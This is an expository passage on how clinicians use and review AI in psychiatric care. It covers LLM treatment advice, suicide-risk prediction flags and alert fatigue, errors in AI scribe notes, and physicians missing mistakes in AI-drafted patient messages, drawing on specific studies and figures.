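Treatment advice is harder to score than a list of symptoms because experts disagree about many treatments. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) therefore audited 41 LLMs without deciding in advance which answers were correct. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 19 cases, with a clinician, a relative or the patient asking for advice, and collected 35,055 answers. They also had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases, from −3 (harmful or clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent).

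The models mostly recommended treatments that they rated well, but this depended on the question. When the models were simply asked what they would recommend, 8 of the 239 commonly recommended options had an average rating below zero. When they were asked about one type of treatment, such as medication or procedures, 136 of 777 did. A clinician who asks whether any procedures are worth trying may get a list of them, even if it would be better to try something else first.

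Many of these suggestions came with conditions. For obsessive-compulsive disorder, 95 percent of answers to the question about procedures recommended deep brain stimulation, which involves implanting electrodes in the brain. But 382 of the 408 answers that mentioned it limited it to patients whose illness had resisted other treatment, and the models rated it −1.8 as an initial treatment. The clinician has to notice that condition and know whether the patient meets it, so it would be dangerous to skim the answer for the name of a treatment.

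Clinicians also received more direct advice than other people. The models recommended consulting a professional in 66 percent of answers to clinicians, compared with 95 percent of answers to patients and relatives. When they mentioned adding antipsychotics to OCD treatment, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 answers to clinicians and only 4 of 82 answers to everyone else. This is sensible if clinicians check the dose, but it also makes it easier for an error to end up in a prescription.

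The clinician's version of each case named the diagnosis, so the audit doesn't show whether the models would flag a wrong one. If Maria's psychiatrist typed in "moderate depression" and asked about medication, the model could give good advice for moderate depression that would be dangerous for Maria.

### The clinician and the AI together

Knowing how accurate a clinician and an AI are separately isn't enough to predict how accurate they will be together. The table compares all three accuracies where researchers measured them or set them in advance. Its last row comes from a trial in general medicine, described by Sánchez, in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4.

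| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an antidepressant (Jacobs and colleagues) | 0.357 | 0.667, set by the researchers | 0.356 |
| Deciding on an autism referral (Leroy and colleagues) | 67% | 76%, set by the choice of cases | 57% |
| Diagnosing written cases in general medicine (Sánchez) | 74% | 92% | 76% |

In each row, the AI alone scored highest, and clinicians with the AI did not score significantly higher than clinicians without it. The results in the first two rows depend on how many errors the researchers planted, so only the last row compares clinicians with a real model's unaltered performance.

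The same pattern appears beyond medicine. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. This fits the earlier arithmetic, in which review helped less as the software improved.

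Results have been better in some medical tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, AI support raised the number of cancers detected from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. In simulated consultations by Cusacovich and colleagues, physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three 75 percent of the time with the AI and 62 percent without it. But the physicians working without the AI couldn't look anything up, so the AI may help less in a normal clinic. One author is also affiliated with the company that makes the tool.

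Sánchez finds that AI improves doctors' performance in narrow detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis, where the evidence is a single trial of written cases. Most psychiatric diagnosis is closer to the open-ended task, because checking it often means asking the patient new questions. Clinicians can't do that with written cases, so experiments that use them may underestimate psychiatrists who would have questioned the patient and overestimate those who would have been too busy.

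Trials with real patients avoid both this problem and the argument over which drug is right. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression* (2025) tested Aifred, a platform that helps clinicians choose depression treatments and follow Canadian guidelines. The trial randomized groups rather than individual patients. According to the journal's summary, it provided preliminary evidence that using the platform over time can improve patients' outcomes.

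The improvement might come from the AI's predictions or from the guidelines, since doctors often don't follow guidelines on dosage and monitoring. If the predictions were right often enough, patients could benefit even if their clinicians never caught a wrong one. To test whether the clinicians' review contributed anything, a trial would have to record which suggestions they rejected and compare their patients with others whose clinicians followed the same advice.

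## What do clinicians do with AI warnings of suicide risk?

A psychiatrist can accept or reject a suggested antidepressant immediately. A warning of suicide risk takes more work, because the clinician has to talk to the patient before judging whether the warning is right, and even then may never find out. Most patients with a warning don't attempt suicide, so a clinician who ignores warnings will usually see no harm follow.

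### From health record to flag

The safety software on Maria's chatbot scans what she writes, but a suicide-risk model scores her risk from her health record before she has said anything. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning to Predict Risk* describes the model at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. It uses the patient's age, sex, race, diagnoses, medicines, past use of health care and level of neighborhood deprivation. Researchers trained it on the records of 3,250 patients who had attempted suicide and 12,695 who had not. Another large model, described in *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*, uses up to five years of a patient's records, including past injuries and poisonings.

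When a patient checks in, the Vanderbilt software estimates the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. If the estimate reaches a threshold, the software flags the patient to the clinician.

Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more people in danger but adds false alarms. *Combining Machine Learning Models and Screening to Enhance Suicide Risk Identification* tested a model on emergency department visits by American Indian patients. When the model flagged roughly the top quarter of scores, it caught 78 percent of cases in which the patient attempted or died by suicide within 90 days, but only 1.2 percent of its flags were correct. When it flagged roughly the top 5 percent, it caught 43 percent of cases, and 3.5 percent of its flags were correct.

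When a model flags a patient as at risk of suicide, the clinician should talk with the patient about it. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes how this should work in the behavioral health clinics of three US health systems. Patients there fill in a depression questionnaire whose ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm. If a patient skips the question or answers no, the clinician may ask nothing further. But if the model has flagged that patient, the clinician should do a full risk assessment anyway, as if the patient had answered yes. The clinician then decides what to do next.

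Clinicians have good reason to look further when a patient answers "no". McCarthy reports in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* that 72 percent of suicides among patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) occurred in people who had screened negative on that ninth question. In the study of American Indian patients, 41 of the 55 people who attempted or died by suicide had not screened positive at any emergency visit in the 90 days before.

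### Why most flagged patients will not attempt suicide

Suppose a clinic uses an AI model to screen 10,000 patients, 50 of whom will attempt suicide in the next three months. The patient numbers are invented, but the model's accuracy is realistic. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies. In the studies that followed patients over time, models flagged about 46 percent of the people who later needed hospital treatment for self-harm (the sensitivity) and left 95 percent of the others unflagged (the specificity).

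| Invented clinic | Will attempt suicide | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 498 | 521 |
| Not flagged | 27 | 9,452 | 9,479 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Only 23 of the 521 flagged patients, or about 1 in 23, will attempt suicide. The model wrongly flags just 5 percent of the patients who won't, but that group is so large that the wrongly flagged patients outnumber the correctly flagged ones by more than 20 to 1.

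In general, if a share *p* of patients will attempt suicide, the model catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then the share of flags that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

This share, called the positive predictive value, depends heavily on *p*. In the invented clinic, where *p* is 0.5 percent, it is 4.4 percent. Among people a hospital has just treated for self-harm, about 16 percent harm themselves again within a year, so the same model's flags would be right 64 percent of the time. But a clinician usually needs to know the risk over the next few days or weeks, which is much lower than the risk over a year.

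REACH VET, the VA's suicide prevention program, has the same problem on a national scale. Each month its model scores every VA patient and flags the 0.1 percent with the highest scores. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model*, recalculated the scores for five months of 2018 and checked what happened in the following 30 days.

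| Average month in 2018 | All patients | Flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 6,277,109 | 6,276 |
| Died by suicide | 179 | 3.4 |
| Attempted or died by suicide | 2,236 | 325 |

About 1 in 19 flagged veterans attempted or died by suicide within the month, roughly 170 times the rate among everyone else, so the flag is meaningful. But only about 1 in 1,850 flagged veterans died by suicide. Even if the model had flagged all 179 veterans who died by suicide, they would have made up fewer than 3 percent of a flagged group this large.

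The harm from a false alarm depends on how clinicians respond to it. A friendly phone call to someone who didn't need it does little harm, but detaining that person would do serious harm. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which a program of contact and follow-up could be cost-effective if the model caught at least 17 percent of cases with a specificity of 95 percent, and cognitive behavioral therapy could be if it caught at least 36 percent. Current models exceed both thresholds.

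Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate to screen patients or decide who gets treatment, because they would miss most people who go on to harm themselves. They want every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm to receive an assessment of their needs and proper aftercare. Their argument is strong for this group, whose risk is high throughout. Assessing everyone is less practical for the VA, which can't interview six million people every month.

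### Learning to ignore flags

In the invented clinic, a clinician who dismissed every flag would be right for 22 of every 23 flagged patients. One who followed up 20 flagged patients would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing no suicide attempts among them, even if the follow-up prevented none. If the follow-up does prevent an attempt, the flag looks like another false alarm.

Clinicians develop alert fatigue when they see too many false alarms and stop responding to alerts. This is a form of under-reliance on the AI, but their experience seems to justify it. A patient given the wrong antidepressant can come back and complain, whereas a clinician who wrongly dismisses a suicide warning may get no such feedback.

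Clinicians have other worries about flags. For *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 clinicians and 10 administrators at three health systems that were testing or preparing to use such models. Clinicians feared that they would be personally liable and that flags would increase demand for services they didn't have. They wanted to know what to do when they couldn't reach a flagged patient, or when the same patient stayed at risk for a long time.

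### Pop-ups and icons at Vanderbilt

A randomized trial at Vanderbilt gives the most direct evidence of how clinicians respond to warnings, although it took place in neurology clinics rather than psychiatric ones. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues chose clinics that did not screen every patient for suicide risk but treated people with Huntington's disease and other disorders linked to suicide (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025).

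Over six months, the software flagged 596 of 7,732 visits because it estimated the patient's risk of a suicide attempt at 2 percent or more. In about half of the flagged visits, chosen at random, an alert popped up on the clinician's screen. In the others, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel, and the clinician had to hover over them to see the same alert. The alert let the clinician record a decision to assess the patient in person.

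| | Pop-up alert | Side panel only |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

Interrupting clinicians with a warning made them about 11 times as likely to decide on a suicide risk assessment, while a quiet flag rarely led to one. HealthITAnalytics reports a similar result from another deployment, where a flag on the clinic schedule was simple and cheap but "not effective".

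Even with the pop-up, clinicians decided to assess the patient in only 42 percent of visits. In nearly half of those visits, the notes contained no assessment. The clinicians may have assessed the patient without recording it, or clicked the button without doing the assessment. They could also leave comments, but they left only 40, mostly about whether they had screened the patient and what they found. In four comments, they said the alert was inappropriate for the patient. The reasons for most of the other dismissals are unknown.

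The trial didn't measure whether clinicians dismissed the right alerts. A neurologist who had known a patient for years might have had good reason to skip the assessment, or might have missed someone in danger. The trial also had too few patients to show whether alerts prevent suicide attempts, and every group received some form of flag.

The model flagged 596 visits, and nobody in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thinking in the next 30 days. The model's risk estimates averaged a little over 3 percent, which would imply about 20 attempts. *Prospective validation of an electronic health record-based, real-time suicide risk model*, an earlier test of the same model, found that staff would have to screen 256 men or 323 women in the highest-risk group for each one who attempted suicide. At that rate, about two attempts would be expected among the flagged visits.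 The model's estimates were therefore probably too high for these clinics, although medical records miss attempts that patients never report.

The trial also can't show how alert fatigue develops, because its 71 clinicians saw an average of only about four pop-ups each in six months. A psychiatrist whose patients are at much higher risk might see four in a morning, and the 42 percent could then fall quickly.

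### The reasons shown beside a flag

Clinicians may take a suicide-risk flag more seriously if they can see why the software raised it. *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (Brown, Benhamou and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey that asked mental health clinicians how they would respond to such flags. Only 68 of the 139 participants gave complete answers.

Healio's *Features of suicide risk flags detected via machine learning greatly influence clinical decision-making* reports that more than 94 percent of participating clinicians wanted to know which features of the patient's record had led to a suicide risk flag, and more than 88 percent said this would influence treatment. Increased thoughts of suicide were more likely to change their decisions than the patient's age or physical health. They were most likely to respond to a flag with a safety plan, which sets out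 what the patient will do in a crisis. But 21 percent said they would use a no-suicide contract, in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide.

These preferences make clinical sense, but they could lead clinicians to ignore correct flags. Two patients may have the same score, one because of recent suicidal thoughts and the other because of her age, chronic pain and several emergency visits. If the model is accurate, both are equally likely to attempt suicide, yet the clinician will probably act only on the first flag. The second may be more useful, because the clinician already knew that a patient with suicidal thoughts was in danger.

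A list of features can also lead clinicians to choose the wrong treatment. Brown and colleagues point out that a feature may help predict suicide without causing it. For example, a patient might miss appointments because they have become hopeless, and the missed appointments might raise their risk score. Sending more reminders might then improve attendance without making the patient safer.

The clinicians also preferred a model that missed nobody, even if that meant many false alarms. Brown warned that clinicians might come to ignore such a model because it would produce so many flags. The survey recorded what clinicians said they would do rather than what they did, and they answered it without the time pressure of seeing patients.

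### Clinicians' ratings and the model's scores

Ignoring an AI warning would be less worrying if clinicians could judge suicide risk better than the AI. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a study by Kate Bentley and colleagues that compared the two at Mass General Brigham, a hospital system in Massachusetts. The study covered 89,957 patients assessed by 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals.

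Each clinician had asked a structured set of questions about suicidal thoughts, plans, past behavior and protective factors, then rated the patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers compared that single rating with machine-learning models that used all 87 items the clinicians had recorded, checking both against which patients came to an emergency department after a suicide attempt within 90 days.

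The study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who attempted suicide had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

| Where the assessment took place | Attempted suicide within 90 days | AUC of clinician's rating | AUC of best model |
|---|---|---|---|
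| Outpatient clinic | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient ward | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency department | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models ranked patients better than the clinicians did in all three settings, and clinicians did worst in the emergency department, where attempts were most common. The comparison is a little unfair to the clinicians, because their four-level rating couldn't separate patients as finely as a continuous score. They were also deciding how much care each patient needed, and if a "high" rating led to treatment that prevented an attempt, the rating would count as a mistake.

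A model with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. Spittal and colleagues calculated that when the Mass General Brigham model flagged enough patients to identify 70 percent of those who attempted suicide within 180 days, only 2.2 percent of its flags were correct.

The models combined the clinicians' observations statistically, but no clinician in the study used a model's score. A formula gives the same answer the same weight in every case, whereas a clinician who sees the score has to decide how far to trust it. They may dismiss it because the patient seems cheerful, or accept it without asking further questions. As in the antidepressant experiment, the advice might bring no overall improvement, so the model's AUC of 0.87 doesn't mean that clinicians who use it will reach 0.87.

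The Vanderbilt researchers found that a statistical combination of their model and face-to-face screening predicted risk better than either alone. That supports collecting both kinds of information, but again a formula, rather than a clinician, combined them. Both results also depend on clinicians asking careful questions. If clinicians ask fewer because they expect the software to find the risk, the model will have worse information.

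### Following up flagged veterans

In REACH VET, a coordinator at each VA facility is responsible for making sure that someone responds to each flag. The coordinator checks a dashboard and notifies the right clinician for each flagged veteran. The clinician then re-evaluates the veteran's care, considers improvements such as a safety plan or closer monitoring, contacts the veteran and documents these steps in a template.

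*Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) reports how often staff completed these steps during the program's first two years. McCarthy's later presentation adds figures for 2021.

| Step | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
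| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
| Clinician tried to contact the veteran | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Contact succeeded, as a share of attempts | 74% | 71% | 89% |

At first, VA clinicians acted on flags about as often as the neurologists who saw pop-ups did. Four years later, they were acting on nearly all flags. The program had no control group for this comparison, but the most likely explanation for the increase is that coordinators followed up with clinicians and the VA counted the results.

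A completed template doesn't show how much the veteran's care changed. Among flagged veterans with no safety plan in the previous two years, 17 percent got one within six months. Before the program, the figure for veterans with similarly high scores was 13 percent. Some of the others may not have needed a plan, but most re-evaluations evidently didn't lead to one.

To estimate the program's effects, McCarthy and colleagues compared flagged veterans with those just below the threshold, and compared both with similar groups from before the program began. Flagged veterans completed more outpatient appointments and had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. The program was also associated with a 5 percent reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt. The true reduction could be larger, because staff who watch patients more closely may record attempts they would otherwise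 have missed.

*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), the latest evaluation, found no association between the program and deaths from suicide or from any cause. It included veterans flagged up to June 2021 and tracked deaths for up to two years. At 24 months, the estimated suicide rate was 8 percent lower than expected without the program, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32 percent fall to a 24 percent rise. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10 percent difference over a year.

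So the program may prevent some suicides, or none. Even if it had prevented every suicide among veterans in the month after they were flagged, that would have been only about 2 percent of the suicides in that month.

In June 2025 the VA introduced a new model, which these evaluations don't cover. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients with elevated suicide risk* describes a version that uses 650 predictors, compared with 61 in the old model, and was developed on data from more than 7 million veterans. The program has flagged more than 130,000 veterans since 2017. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that Congress has encouraged the VA to use predictive models, although critics object to the program's treatment of women.

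### Patients without a flag

A clinician may also take the absence of a flag as a sign that the patient is safe, which would be a form of automation bias. In the invented clinic, a patient without a flag has about a 1 in 350 chance of attempting suicide, compared with 1 in 200 for patients overall. That difference is too small to justify skipping a question.

In the VA data, 98 percent of suicides were among veterans the model had not flagged. Harris and colleagues call these veterans "lower risk" rather than "low risk" because many are still in considerable danger. Spittal and colleagues worry that a focus on risk assessment can be "falsely reassuring" and distract hospitals from seeing and treating every patient properly.

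A missing flag means even less if the record is out of date, as Maria's would be after a breakup last weekend. The models' accuracy also varies by setting. The Vanderbilt model had an AUC of 0.84 across the health system but only 0.63 among psychiatric inpatients, so a missing flag is least informative on a psychiatric ward.

Besides using flags, the VA screens its patients for suicide risk every year. Of those who had received care in the previous 12 months, 88 percent had completed the screening, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *VA Reports Record Levels of Veteran Suicide Risk Screening and Follow-Up Evaluations* (2026). Of those found to be at risk, 96 percent had a further evaluation and a support plan within 24 hours. Screening also misses people, but it gives veterans without a flag a chance to say they are in trouble.

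*Suicide Risk Evaluations and Suicide in the Veterans Health Administration* found that only a few parts of clinicians' assessments were associated with later suicide, particularly suicidal thoughts, access to firearms and preparations for an attempt. A psychiatrist can ask about all three in a few minutes, whether or not the software has flagged the patient.

None of these studies directly tested whether clinicians ask fewer questions when no flag appears. In the Vanderbilt trial, clinicians documented an assessment in 4 percent of visits with only the side panel, compared with 8 percent of visits by similar patients the year before. They may have been waiting for the software to interrupt them, or the two years may have differed in some other way. Researchers could test this better in the trial by Stumbo and colleagues, where clinics start using the model at different times, in random order.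 They could compare how often clinicians assess unflagged patients before and after the flags begin.

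## Do clinicians check the notes and messages that AI drafts?

A suicide-risk model scores Maria from her health record, and software may have drafted part of that record. The clinician who signs a draft should correct its mistakes first. Researchers can check a signed note more easily than the choice of an antidepressant, because they can compare the note with a recording of what the patient said. Most of the direct evidence, though, comes from general medicine.

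### From a conversation to a signed note

*AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (Gülegen, Haaf and colleagues, 2026) describes how one ambient scribe, QUIXXS, works. A smartphone records the doctor and patient. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, and the program disguises the patient's identity and identifies which speaker is the doctor. An LLM, GPT-4, summarizes the transcript in segments of about five minutes and links the summaries. The program then sorts the information into a template with fields such as medication, family history and diagnosis. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

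Mistakes can enter at each of these stages. In one test interview, a patient correctly spelled "radio" backward, a check on concentration, but the transcript left out two of the five letters and made him look impaired. Another patient said her relationship had ended five or six months earlier, but the transcript said years, so the note lost the link between the breakup and her current depression.

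The software can also attribute a statement to the wrong person. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of the technology, lists this as a known fault, along with omissions and unsupported statements. It cites one study in which 70 percent of draft notes had at least one error, and another in which scribes omitted or got wrong an average of 26 percent of key clinical details. Neither figure is specific to psychiatry.

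A scribe may also make a note sound more thorough than the interview was. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a focus group with eight psychiatrists in Dubai who had just tried a scribe with actors playing patients. One had asked whether the patient could hear any voices, and the software wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist liked the clinical wording, but Bokhari and colleagues warn that such a phrase can imply that the clinician assessed a symptom when nobody asked about it. If a clinic's template has a standard line about consent to the recording, software could fill that in even if nobody asked the patient.

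Errors like these are hard to see because the draft still reads like a competent note. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an AI scribe that turned the name of the heart drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A cardiologist would probably notice the mistake, but in a psychiatric note the same sentence would look like loss of pleasure, one of the main symptoms of depression.

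### Six interviews in Berlin

Gülegen and colleagues tested the QUIXXS software on six simulated admission interviews at the Charité university hospital in Berlin. Nurses, residents and volunteers with no medical training played the patients, and the interviewers didn't know in advance which disorder they would present. QUIXXS and the interviewer each wrote a report. Raters with psychiatric training compared both reports with the audio, using a list of 209 items such as whether the patient used nicotine or had visual hallucinations.

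The AI reports averaged about 47 errors each, and the human reports about 13. Most of the AI's errors were omissions, which averaged 33.5 per AI report and 6.3 per human report. The AI reports also contained more statements that the audio didn't support (13.2 per report, compared with 7.0), but that difference could be due to chance.

| Part of the report | Human report, items correct | AI report, items correct |
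|---|---|---|
| Family history | 100% | 100% |
| Medical history | 98% | 92% |
| Medication | 95% | 88% |
| Psychiatric history | 97% | 79% |
| Psychopathology | 96% | 74% |
| Current complaints | 100% | 60% |
| Preliminary diagnosis | 83% | 42% |

The software did best on plain facts and much worse on psychopathology (signs and symptoms such as disordered thinking, low mood and hallucinations). In the first interview, the clinician recorded passive wishes to be dead but no suicidal thoughts or plans. The AI wrote "Suicidality is present" and added hallucinations, mistrust and obsessive thoughts, all of which the researchers marked as errors. In the second interview, it recorded "flight of ideas" in a depressed patient. This is a rapid jumping between thoughts that is typical of mania, so a later reader could take it as a sign of bipolar disorder.

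Part of the problem is that a transcript contains only words. The AI reported that both patients moved unusually slowly, although it couldn't see them and the clinician had found their movements normal. When a template has a field for movement, the software may guess what to put there.

The many omissions also limit how much a reviewer can correct by reading the draft. If a clinician deleted every unsupported statement in an average AI report but restored nothing that was missing, the report would still have about 34 errors, two and a half times as many as one the clinician wrote from scratch. To find the omissions, the clinician has to remember the interview or go back to the recording.

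Human notes contain mistakes too. In the second interview, the clinician wrote that the patient had recalled all three words in a memory test, but the AI report correctly recorded that she had not.

Six simulated interviews are too few to estimate error rates precisely. Real patients may be harder to follow than actors, but models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes. The company that makes QUIXXS is among the study's listed affiliations. Gülegen and colleagues conclude that a qualified professional must review each report, but they didn't test whether reviewers would find the errors. They expect correcting a draft to take much less time than writing a report, and plan to measure this.

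### Flags on counseling summaries

Yang and Ha (August 2026) applied automated rules to 139 summaries that a Korean LLM had written from counseling transcripts. The rules flagged 57 of them (41 percent) for possible unsupported content.

A flag meant that the summary contained an important clinical or risk-related keyword that appeared in neither the transcript nor a reference summary of the same session. Nobody checked whether the flagged statements were false. If a client said she wanted to disappear and the summary called her suicidal, the word "suicidal" could trigger a flag even though her therapist might agree with it. The rule could also miss a serious error, such as a summary saying that a client had taken an overdose when she had described her brother's, because every keyword would match the transcript.

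The true rate of invented content could therefore be higher or lower than 41 percent. Other rules flagged overconfident diagnoses in 32 percent of summaries and medicalized language in 55 percent. In eight summaries (6 percent), the AI included no equivalent for words about self-harm or suicide in the source material. These omissions may matter most, since a clinician who read only the summary would have no reason to look further.

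At least one rule flagged 127 of the 139 summaries, so a clinic that used these rules to choose which drafts to read carefully would have to read almost all of them that way. The LLM was also small, so the results are weak evidence about the best current scribes.

### What clinicians change before they sign

*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians changed most notes before signing them, and edited the assessment and plan most heavily. Those whose work involved more complex reasoning said they spent more effort correcting errors and restoring missing details. Some used the AI scribe only for the sections they trusted, which would be sensible in psychiatry if the scribe drafts family history reliably but not psychopathology.

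Many of these edits change clinical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzed notes from 200 encounters. Clinicians most often edited orders such as lab tests (40 percent), followed by symptoms (30 percent), prescriptions (27 percent) and descriptions of diagnoses (26 percent). They changed terminology and style much less often. They fixed facts, adjusted how certain a diagnosis sounded, and rewrote patients' expressions as clinical findings.

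These studies show that people read at least parts of the drafts, but they can't show how many mistakes the readers missed. Five recorded edits could mean that a clinician corrected five of six errors in a note, or five of the 47 in an average Berlin draft.

There is even less evidence from mental health care. One psychiatrist in Dubai estimated that the AI did 90 percent of the work and left 10 percent for editing. This is an estimate of effort, and the remaining 10 percent could include the most dangerous mistakes. Another psychiatrist noticed that the software had recorded a patient's mood as "euphoric" when it was not. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, physicians and psychologists reported omissions, occasional inaccuracies and too little about the psychological and social side of patients' problems.

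None of these studies counted how many errors psychiatrists or therapists caught in AI drafts. The closest evidence is the experiment by Maslej and colleagues, in which psychiatrists rated faulty summaries only somewhat lower than good ones. However, a clinician who had just spent an hour with the patient might notice more of the errors.

### Messages sent with the mistake still in them

Patients also write to their clinicians through online portals, and LLMs can draft the replies. The clinician can send the draft unchanged, edit it or write a new reply.

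In several early deployments, clinicians left most of the drafts unused. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a live study that pooled results from primary care, dermatology, oncology and psychiatry. Physicians used 17.5 percent of drafts at first, and use rose to 36 percent in a follow-up that added nurses. Clinicians sent 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals in New York used 19 percent of drafts.

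Low use of AI drafts gives some protection against automation bias, but it doesn't show that clinicians reject the right ones. A psychiatrist may keep a dangerous reply because it sounds kind, or discard a good one that doesn't sound like them. In one study that Hu and colleagues review, AI replies to 50 negative patient messages were about three times as long as clinicians' replies and could escalate an emotional exchange, a risk that seems especially relevant to psychiatry.

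The most direct test of review is a 2025 simulation in primary care by Biro and colleagues, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed AI replies to 18 patient messages. The researchers had included four replies with serious mistakes:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
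- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

On average, the 20 physicians in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each mistake, and only one corrected all four. Their catch rate of about a third is close to that of the hypothetical hurried reviewer described earlier, who caught 30 percent of mistakes and made a fairly accurate AI worse. Most physicians missed even a dangerous mistake, with only five noticing the problem with the child's reply.

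Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each mistake, so at least four edited each draft but left the mistake in. A clinic that treats editing as proof of checking would wrongly conclude that these physicians had reviewed the drafts carefully.

Ninety percent of the physicians nevertheless said they trusted the drafts, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use, so clinicians' confidence was again a poor guide to errors.

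The simulation was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer. All the physicians worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have missed the same dangers when writing their own replies. A psychiatrist who knows the patient might also do better. Suppose a patient writes that she has stopped sleeping and feels wonderful, and the AI drafts a reply congratulating her on feeling better. Her own psychiatrist might recognize the start of mania, while a colleague covering the inbox might send the draft unchanged.

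### When a correction takes more effort

A clinician can sign a draft with one click, but correcting it takes typing, and checking what the patient said may mean searching the recording, if the clinic still has it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people as evidence that people are less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so takes extra effort.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with online workers rather than clinicians. They looked at ten tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions and judged whether a figure, supposedly extracted by an AI, was correct. Half of them had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

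Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent compared with 66 percent), but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. In the earlier formula, the extra effort lowered both *d*, the share of errors caught, and *w*, the share of correct outputs spoiled.

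Making corrections harder doesn't always increase the number of errors, but it does change which errors remain. That may be a bad tradeoff in a psychiatric note. Clinicians save time when they stop rewording harmless sentences, but leaving in a false report of a suicide attempt can do lasting damage.

How often participants caught an error depended much more on the kind of error than on the typing. They caught 82 percent of errors such as swapped digits and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that took an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Psychiatrists know their subject far better than these participants knew emissions accounting, so they should do better than 31 percent. But they may still miss an unjustified "flight of ideas" more often than a misspelled drug name, because only the misspelling is visible on the page.

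People with a favorable view of AI accepted more wrong figures. Skeptics rejected more correct ones but were still more accurate overall, perhaps because four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong. With a scribe that is usually right, a skeptic would have fewer errors to find and more chances to wrongly change something correct. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, so telling clinicians to try harder may not help much.

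### What clinicians gain

AI scribes benefit the clinicians who use them, and the best evidence comes from randomized trials in general medicine. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, describes a trial by Lukac and colleagues that assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to use one of two scribes, DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to work as usual. Physicians with either scribe reported a lower workload. Both scribes also improved scores on a measure of well-being, according to *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*.

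*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports a larger fall in burnout, from 51.9 percent of clinicians to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe. The evidence is weaker, though, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and 30 days is too short to show whether the relief lasts.

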